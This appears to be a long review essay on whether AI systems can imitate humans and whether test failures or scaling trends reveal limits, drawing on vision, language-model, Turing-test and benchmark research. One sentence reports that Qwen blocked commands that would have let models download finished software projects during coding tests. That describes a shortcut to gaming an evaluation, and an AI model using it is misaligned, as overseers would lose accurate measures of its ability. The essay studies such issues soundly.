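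Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on Chinese text and compared them with three sets of reading data. The largest model improved predictions of total reading time more than twice as much as the smallest for a detective novel, but only about a quarter as much as the smallest for Wikipedia-style passages. Larger models therefore do not always predict reading time worse than smaller ones, although the largest model here had only 1.4 billion parameters.

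Larger models may also make human-like predictions internally that do not appear in their final output. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and most studies use only the last one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) extracted predictions from the inner layers of 21 models and found that those of larger models fitted human data at least as well as those of smaller ones. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that the study chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This probably favours larger models, which usually have more layers to choose from.

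### More accurate vision, less human features

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and 84 image classifiers rely on to recognise an object. The more accurate classifiers tended to match people less closely.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares hundreds of networks, some more accurate than humans, with people playing an online game. The players highlighted the parts of a picture that identify the object. The network that matched them best accounted for about half of the variation in what they highlighted. Networks more accurate than that one matched people much less well, and often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

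The study also compared networks with recordings from neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. The match improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, then declined as accuracy rose further. A 2023 network with superhuman accuracy matched the neurons no better than one from 2019.

More accurate networks don't have to rely on less human-like features, though. When Fel's team trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people, the networks became both more human-like and more accurate. Ordinary training doesn't reward human-like features, because a network that correctly identifies an animal from a watermark scores as well as one that uses the animal's shape.

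The conflict between capability and human likeness is stricter for mistakes, because a network that never makes mistakes cannot share any with people. Error consistency measures how far two observers get the same pictures right and wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) calculates that, on a standard set of unusual images, the highest possible consistency with people is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67 per cent. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, consistency falls to 0. Networks made more human-like errors when fine detail was removed from the images, but they were also somewhat less accurate.

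*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people's errors on distorted images agree more with other people's errors than with those of almost any current model.

This conflict applies only to a network that always gives its best answer. A network that could also predict which pictures people get wrong could give the human answer on request.

### Matching brains and matching behaviour

Networks downloaded from different developers differ in many ways besides size. To isolate the effect of scale, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision networks themselves. They compared them with recordings from four areas of the primate visual system and with the pattern of mistakes that primates make when they recognise objects. On a scale where 1 is the best attainable score, they fitted these curves:

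match to brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. The match to brain recordings levels off at 0.48, while the match to behaviour keeps rising towards 1, but very slowly. To halve the remaining gap, a developer would need 2^(1/0.06), or roughly 100,000, times as much computation, which can be a severe practical limit even though the curve has no ceiling below 1.

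Curves of this form can level off or keep rising but cannot turn downwards, so they would not have shown a decline like the one Linsley and his colleagues found. The behavioural test used only 240 images and covered only object recognition, so it is weak evidence about more complicated behaviour.

Language models show a similar levelling off. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters matched brain recordings as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did worse. The apparent gains from size may be partly due to larger models supplying more numbers from which to predict brain activity, which helps even if the models have learned nothing. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that corrected for this using untrained models of the same size and found that the advantage of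 larger models shrank or reversed.

### What post-training changes

Developers build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then using post-training to turn it into a helpful assistant. These two stages seem to affect human-likeness in opposite ways.

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability language models gave to those responses. In the Qwen family, newer base models predicted the responses better than older ones. But across three model families, post-trained versions predicted them less well than their own base models in almost every comparison.

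The gap has also widened, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, in units of the typical spread. Even the larger figure is below 0.2, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The wider gap doesn't prove that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones, because the base models have improved.

One likely cause is that post-training rewards correct answers. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

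Post-training also reduces variety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and the first model learns to produce answers with high scores. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

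A larger β lets the model move further from its original behaviour to increase its reward. Suppose a base model gives two answers equally often, and the first has a reward 0.1 higher. If β is 10, the trained model will give the first answer 73 per cent of the time. If β is 50, it will do so more than 99 per cent of the time, so a slight preference among the raters nearly eliminates an answer that half of people might give.

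Larger models seem to lose more variety in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that the variety of text increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in post-trained ones, possibly because larger models fit the post-training examples more closely. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found strong narrowing after the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example answers, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. Base models also converged on similar answers under some prompts, so post-training may partly amplify an existing tendency.

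### Default and requested imitation

A model that behaves like an assistant by default may still be able to imitate people when asked. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona, for example, doubled how often it passed as human in typed chat. Researchers therefore need to measure a model's default behaviour separately from the best imitation they can get from it.

*SimBench* comes closer to measuring requested imitation, because it asked post-trained models to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Scores generally rose with model size. Across eight models, they correlated more strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), than with scores on competition mathematics (0.48). If a model can state the right percentages, a simple program can pick answers at random in those proportions and reproduce the group's variety, even if the model itself would give the same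 answer every time.

Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, post-trained versions did better than base models, which seems to contradict Binz's results. The difference may come partly from the method, because for base models the researchers used the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of asking for percentages. Post-training helped most on questions where people largely agreed, and it hurt on those where they were most divided. Extra reasoning before answering did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5.

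However, more capable models don't always imitate people better when asked to. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) ran 30 tests on 12 models and found that bigger, newer and smarter models were often worse, though the differences were small overall.

Post-training can also damage a model's ability to imitate on request. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon favoured that side by default. With more training, they increasingly failed to answer from the other side's perspective even when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched it. Training them only to recognise the two views restored much of the lost ability and left their default behaviour mostly unchanged. Commercial post-training is less one-sided,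 so the experiment doesn't measure how much of this ability today's chatbots have lost.

Requests to imitate one individual also have limits. Binz and colleagues gave models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses. A persona can help a model pass for a plausible person without helping it predict what a particular person will do next. Further training worked better. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices, predicted responses in new experiments better than its base model did, by 0.28. On the same scale, post-training had made Qwen3.5 worse by 0.16.

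## Why does a failed test not show that a limit exists?

Judges took GPT-4.5 for a person twice as often when it was given a persona. Centaur, a Llama model trained on people's choices, predicts those choices better than the ordinary Llama model it was built from. Someone who had tested either model before the change could easily have mistaken its poor result for a limit on what it could do.

A failed test shows only that a particular model failed with particular instructions. It takes more evidence to show that the model can't do the task, and still more to show that no model built the same way can, or that no artificial system can. One failure therefore gives little support to the claim that a limit exists in principle, although one success would refute it.

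### What a failure can mean

A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested, because the testers' prompts, tools or training did not bring the ability out (poor elicitation), or because the test also required something irrelevant that the system couldn't do. Psychologists who study babies and animals have dealt with this problem for decades. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their solution to machines by separating competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

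Babies drop their favourite toys and don't seem to expect them to fall. But when researchers tested them, babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently knew that unsupported objects fall, and dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands.

A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

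Firestone describes several cases in which a fairer test changed the conclusion about a machine. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier call a cat a dog, and some researchers took this as evidence that machines process images in an astonishingly different way. Another team put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers to make their input more like that of a human eye. The changes that still fooled the classifiers also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

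In other cases, researchers placed the machine's restrictions on people. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "stripes on a swirling background". When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

One difference between people and machines held up under this kind of scrutiny. Nine image networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Poor eyesight or a restricted choice of answers could not explain this. Even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone thinks the networks really lacked the ability, though he accepts that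 another test might still reveal it. Even if they did lack it, that would be a limit of one design. The experimenters suggested that networks might learn the task efficiently if engineers fundamentally changed how the networks group parts of an image into objects.

For output imitation, a failure caused by a bad prompt is still a failure, because the judge sees only what the system does. But if the failure is one of performance rather than competence, the model already has the ability and may pass as soon as somebody finds better instructions. A model that lacks the ability needs more training or a new design.

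### How much a hundred failures tell us

Suppose a system attempts a test 100 times and never passes. If it has a probability p of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

probability of 100 failures = (1 − p)^100

If the true success rate is 3 per cent, the chance of 100 straight failures is just under 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, 100 failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 3 per cent. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n failures and no successes. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 straight failures.

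A low success rate can still be useful. A system that succeeds 1 per cent of the time will fail 100 times in a row in more than a third of such experiments. But if a developer can recognise a good answer, running the system 500 times will produce at least one in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the developer can then train the system on the good answers. (This doesn't help in a live conversation, where the machine gets only one chance at each reply.)

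The rule also applies only to the system tested, under the conditions of the test. If we make a hundred attempts with the same bad prompt, we learn much more about that prompt than about the model.

Failures are evidence of a limit, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the failures would have been without one. Suppose someone gives a limit a 50 per cent chance of existing and then watches ten generations of systems fail. If each generation would have had a 20 per cent chance of passing without a limit, the ten failures raise the probability of a limit to 90 per cent. If each would have had only a 1 per cent chance, because the engineers were not nearly skilled enough, the probability rises to only about 53 per cent. But nobody knows how close a system is to passing a test that no system has yet passed.

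### A parallel from mathematics

A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin has a similar asymmetry. It concerns the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of binary digits, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, and anyone can prove this by writing a short program that prints it. Proving that a string has high complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that nobody has thought of.

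Chaitin's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, is that any consistent formal system can prove this only up to a certain length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the system can prove, for some particular string, that no program of 20,000 digits or fewer prints it.
2. A programmer can write a program that searches through all the system's proofs until it finds one of this kind, and then prints the string that the proof is about.
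3. This program must contain the system's axioms and rules and the instructions for searching. Suppose these take 10,000 digits. It must also contain the number 20,000, which takes 15 binary digits. Its total length is about 10,015 digits.
4. A program of about 10,015 digits therefore prints a string that supposedly no program of 20,000 digits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the system cannot contain such a proof.

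Yet almost all long strings have high complexity. There are fewer than 2^20,001 programs of up to 20,000 digits, so they can print fewer than one in 2^9,999 of the strings that are 30,000 digits long. The formal system can prove that nearly all of these strings need a program longer than 20,000 digits, but it can't prove this for any particular string.

Searching for a successful imitation is like searching for a short program. Finding one proves that it can exist, but failing to find one may mean either that none exists or that nobody has tried the right approach.

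This is only an analogy, because Chaitin's theorem is about formal proofs of the length of programs and does not imply that a limit on imitation would be impossible to prove. Turing's proof about the halting problem, for example, establishes a limit on every program anyone could write. Scientists can also accept that a limit exists on strong evidence, without a formal proof. The tests also differ, since anyone can check exactly whether a program prints the right string, whereas tests of imitation give statistical results. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that restrict their use.

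### BabyVision

A recent test of vision shows how hard it is to interpret failures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 questions about pictures, chosen to require little language or knowledge. The tasks include finding the odd one out among similar patterns, following a line through a tangle, counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden, and working out how a shape would look when rotated. The first four rows of the table give the paper's results from January 2026. The other rows give figures that Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published in August.

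| Who took the test | Published | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 adults | January 2026 | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | January 2026 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | January 2026 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | August 2026 | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, able to run code | August 2026 | 85.6% |

The January results were good evidence that those models were bad at these tasks. Chen and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting for each commercial model, ran the test repeatedly, and had two experts check every question. They also measured human performance instead of assuming that people would score 100 per cent. This partly avoids what the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology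 of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens the validity of comparisons between people and neural networks. All 16 adults tested had at least a bachelor's degree, though, so they may not be typical.

The comparison with children is weaker because it used only 20 questions and children from a single school. According to a chart in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds scored about 40 per cent and Gemini about 45, a difference of one question. Firestone's point applies to the children too, since a three-year-old who has to sit through a test may see more than the score shows.

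Even in January, one model's score of zero was a poor guide to what other models could do. On one set of questions about following lines, eight of the 12 models scored zero, but GPT-5.2 scored 55.6 per cent and Gemini 83.3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues think that models fail because they turn pictures into something like a verbal description before reasoning about them, and lose details that words can't capture, such as the exact curve of an edge. If so, the failures point to a limit of one method. Requiring an answer in words might also hide an ability a model has, so the researchers gave 280 similar questions to image generators, which could answer by drawing on the picture. The best scored 18.3 per cent. This does not rule out a hidden ability in the original models, because the image generators were different systems and the scores are not directly comparable.

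None of the three generators drew a correct route through any of the 18 mazes, with three attempts at each maze. Chen and colleagues conclude that current architectures cannot keep track of a path over such a long sequence, but the result does not support so strong a claim. If one generator's 54 attempts were independent, its true success rate could still be about 5 per cent. Repeated attempts at the same maze are probably not independent, and if each maze counts as one attempt, the rate could be as high as 15 per cent. Both figures apply only to that generator with those instructions.

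By August, Qwen's new model had more than doubled its predecessor's score, though both had 27 billion parameters. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that progress on these tasks may require new designs or training methods as well as larger models. The new model gained another 20 points when it could write and run programs, which could, for example, enlarge part of a picture or compare two shapes pixel by pixel. Testers who didn't let the model do this would have underestimated its ability. Qwen also reports a score of only 12.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without code, but companies have little incentive to get the best performance from a competitor's model.

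Neither score measures how well a machine imitates people. The adults got only 80 per cent on questions that asked them to find two matching patterns, so a perfect imitator would have to get a fifth of those wrong.

### When a success misleads

A success proves that a system can pass a particular test, but the test may not require the ability its designers had in mind. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered 42.9 per cent of the questions in MMMU, a university-level test about pictures, without seeing the pictures. When Qwen tested its models on writing whole software projects, it prevented a cruder shortcut by blocking commands that would have let them download the finished project.

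Test questions may also leak into a model's training data. The BabyVision pictures came from the web, and the questions and answers have been public since January, so a model released in August may have trained on them. Qwen's notes on its testing methods mention no check for this. Alibaba is also not a fully independent tester, since one of its researchers helped create BabyVision. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that models now master in months tests that designers expected to stay hard for years, but real progress and training on the test can each produce such a rapid rise in scores.

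New, unpublished questions would help to separate the two. An outside test by Roboflow (2026), a company that sells computer vision tools, is a weaker check. It ranked Qwen3.8-27B 37th of 69 models at counting objects in pictures, with a score of 64.9 per cent. The test used different pictures and tasks, so it doesn't show that the BabyVision score is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat that score as a measure of general vision ability.

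Lenient marking can also inflate a score. A program marked the image generators' drawings, and it agreed with human markers on 96.1 per cent of its verdicts on the best generator. If all its errors had been in the generator's favour, they would have added about four percentage points to the generator's score. Human judges can be far more lenient, as ELIZA's wins against real people showed.

When a machine passes an imitation test, the judges have failed to find a difference, so the same cautions apply to its success. The judges may have lacked the skill, asked the wrong questions or had too little time. A program may still find a difference that they missed, as one did with Zhang and colleagues' captions.

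## Can the limit be read off the trend of progress?

A series of test scores over several years might be more informative than a single test, which measures one system on one day. Progress in many fields follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat. Even if AI is on such a curve, fitting it to the scores so far rarely shows the level at which it will flatten until progress has already slowed.

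### Two curves that start out the same

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If something starts at 1, has a growth constant of r a year and can never exceed a ceiling K, its size after t years is:

K / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−rt))

While the size is small compared with K, growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at half of K, the curve's inflection point, and then slows. The table shows two curves, both with a growth constant of 1 a year.

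| Years | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 35.5 |
| 5 | 37.6 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 44.6 | 80.3 |

One curve has twice the ceiling of the other, but they differ by only 6 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. With real data, nobody knows the growth constant either, which makes the ceiling even harder to find. If the lower curve had a growth constant of 1.05 instead of 1, the two would stay within 5 per cent of each other for all three years.

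Measurements of AI are much rougher than that. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. When METR (2026) changed its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Errors of that size could hide the difference between the two curves even in the fourth year, when the lower one has passed its inflection point.

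Statisticians have found the same problem in many fields. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that S-curves often fit past data well but predict the future poorly, unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. More early measurements don't help much. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) recommends using a few points spread along the whole curve rather than many at one end, but a forecaster who has seen only the beginning can't do this.

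A forecaster can sometimes work out the ceiling without relying on the trend. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than there are, so the size of the population gives an upper limit before the curve starts to flatten. For language models, the closest equivalent is the entropy of human text, which no model's loss can go below.

### The floor in the scaling laws

A language model's loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more parameters and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla, describes the trend with this formula:

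L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's loss after training, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of them.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the results of many training runs.
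- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. According to the paper, it should correspond to the entropy of the text.

The paper's estimate of E was 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce it. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the results from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their estimate was 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values.

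A difference of 0.13 is large compared with the part of the loss that developers can still remove. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each, the original constants put the loss 0.23 nats per token above the floor, while the new ones put it 0.16 above. Even with an excess of 0.01 nats per token, the guarantee that a judge can't reliably spot the machine runs out after 200 tokens.

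The new constants also show how slowly a model approaches the floor. Halving both kinds of extra loss takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, and therefore roughly 50 times as much computation. Reducing the extra loss from 0.16 to 0.01 nats would take about five million times as much computation. If the formula still held at that scale, this would be a severe practical limit for anyone who relied on size alone.

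The trend may not show where the limit is, and the data leave a lot of room for disagreement. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of published training results and looked for curve constants that fitted them at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set.

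The fitted floor, E, could also partly reflect a limit of this type of network. If such a network could never learn some pattern in human text, however large it became, E would include the resulting loss as well as the entropy of the text. A different design might then reach a loss below E.

### What a floor would not tell us

Even if researchers knew E exactly, they would have only a single number for how unpredictable the text is. They could not tell from that number which skills a model needs to predict the text as well as E allows.

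The loss is also an average over all tokens, so an important skill can have almost no effect on it. For example, remembering which character in a story knows about the murder might matter for only one token in 10,000. If a model learns this skill and the probability it gives those tokens rises from 1 to 99 per cent, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005 nats, about a sixtieth of the standard error in the newer estimate of E. But a reader might notice at once that the model no longer loses track of the plot.

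The loss can therefore look almost flat on a chart while the model is still learning things that a judge would notice. A perfect predictor would have nothing left to learn, but according to the formula, no finite amount of computation brings the loss all the way down to its floor.

### Why scores can jump

Scores on particular tasks are often less smooth than the loss, partly because many tasks have several steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10.

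| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. As its accuracy on each step improves from 50 to 80 per cent, it appears to make little progress on the whole task. A later improvement from 90 to 99 per cent per step raises its score on the whole task from about 35 to 90 per cent. Someone who had plotted only the final scores might have concluded, just before that rise, that the task was close to impossible for such models.

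*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems in Korean. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. The researchers used the weaker models' results to predict how the five best would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Division is not a skill that large models suddenly acquire, so the researchers suspect that the smaller models carried earlier mistakes into the final step.

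The same arithmetic can apply to conversation. If a machine gets through each reply without an obvious giveaway 90 per cent of the time, it will get through ten replies only 35 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in each reply could turn a machine that usually fails into one that usually passes, with little warning from earlier results. (Judges are more forgiving than this in practice, because people also write odd replies.)

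### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps for several years. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, which they called emergent, were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. If they were right, no one could extrapolate from smaller models to predict what the next one would be able to do.

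In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be an effect of the scoring. Many measures gave full marks for an exact answer and none for a near miss. When the researchers used measures that change gradually, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

Later work found that this did not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and measured the probability they gave to the correct choice in multiple-choice tests. Even on this gradual measure, performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

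*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) disagrees with both camps. The study trained small models with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. With some starting numbers, performance rose steadily with size, and with others it jumped. On this account, a larger model is more likely to learn a skill, but whether a particular model learns it depends partly on luck. Training many copies of a large model would cost too much, so the study used small models and larger ones that it partly reset. We therefore don't know how much luck matters for the biggest systems.

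The mirage argument is right about many of the early examples, and it helps forecasters, since a gradual measure may show progress that a pass mark hides. But the jumps still matter, because a judge's verdict is all or nothing. Anyone who wants to know when machines will pass has to predict the jump.

### The dispute over METR's time horizons

The most influential chart of AI progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system is expected to complete half the time. For GPT-4 this was about four minutes. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling every seven months.

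Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, so growth should already have been slowing. They also tried a more detailed fit that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. This fit put the inflection point for basic abilities in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

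Their simple S-curve had about a twelfth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The S-curve has an extra number to adjust. They also fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential as a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, an error of an hour on a recent model counts for far more than an error of a few seconds on an old one, so the most recent models largely determine the shape of the S-curve.

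The plateau did not come when predicted. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released after the analysis was above the projected curve. That counts against this particular S-curve, but someone could fit another with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. Ge and colleagues had also presented their curve only as a plausible alternative to exponential growth.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the organisation does not use a logistic curve. METR has seen no sign of slowing, and with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes". This is a good reason to distrust any ceiling fitted to METR's data, but it also means the data can't rule out a ceiling.

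*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, fitted four types of curve to METR's newer data, and all four fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI systems would complete half of all month-long tasks by about September 2028. They would reach that point by about November 2027 if growth accelerates, and almost certainly never if it follows an S-curve.

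The trend is also hard to interpret because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Progress that looks steady on METR's scale may not look steady if difficulty is measured another way.

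### Different tasks, different trends

By the autumn of 2026, researchers could find evidence for almost any shape of curve. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

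The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is slower than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of the research tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by contrast, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic that estimated capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

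These findings don't necessarily conflict. Developers can use automatic checks to train models on code and mathematics, but it is much harder to check whether a research idea is good. Progress could therefore slow on one kind of task while it speeds up on another, and anyone forecasting imitation has to decide which kind it resembles.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that an early result can be a poor guide to later ones. The test consists of game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that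 OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent.

In March, a forecaster had only a few scores close to zero, which were compatible with a quick rise, a slow one or none at all. Even the September score depended heavily on the software used to connect the model to the test. That score came from the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game.

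Scores on this test must now level off, because nothing can score more than 100 per cent. Any test with a maximum mark eventually produces an S-curve. The maximum mark sets the top of that curve, so the top doesn't show the limit of the machine's ability.

Forecasts based on trends can also greatly underestimate progress. One group of researchers measured the length of tasks, in the time a person would need, that models could complete without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this length would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set.

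### New methods can start a new curve

Anyone who extends a curve fitted to past results assumes that whatever produced those results will continue. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared the limit of propellers, then jet engines took over and improved in turn. Each technology had its own S-curve. An engineer with good data on propellers could have worked out their limit correctly and still been wrong about how fast aircraft would fly.

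Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for AI. If overall ability is the product of several S-curves that begin one after another, it can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. The past trend would then depend on a series of breakthroughs, and we can't tell from the data whether another is coming.

A new method may also cause a burst of growth that can't last. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and predicts that the pace will drop again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. While a method uses 1 per cent of the budget, a company can increase its use of the method a hundredfold without increasing the budget. After that, use of the method can grow only as fast as the budget.

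For people who don't trust any model of the causes, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it has so far. If we count from 2019, this rule gives the AI trend about seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two. But the estimate depends on the starting date. If we count from 2024, when growth sped up, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 50 per cent.

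### The missing series for imitation

All these charts measure capability, and a system can become more capable without becoming more like people. To look for a plateau in imitation, we would need a long series of comparable imitation scores, and nobody has one.

The Turing test results for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come closest to showing a trend, but the test's format, length or instructions changed along with the model. Nobody could tell from the scores whether machines are getting better at imitating people. Studies of simulated survey answers are also hard to compare because they use different questions and different scores. Binz and colleagues did compare several generations of Qwen models on the same psychology experiments, but that is a short series from one developer, and it measures how well the models predict people's responses, not how they behave on their own.

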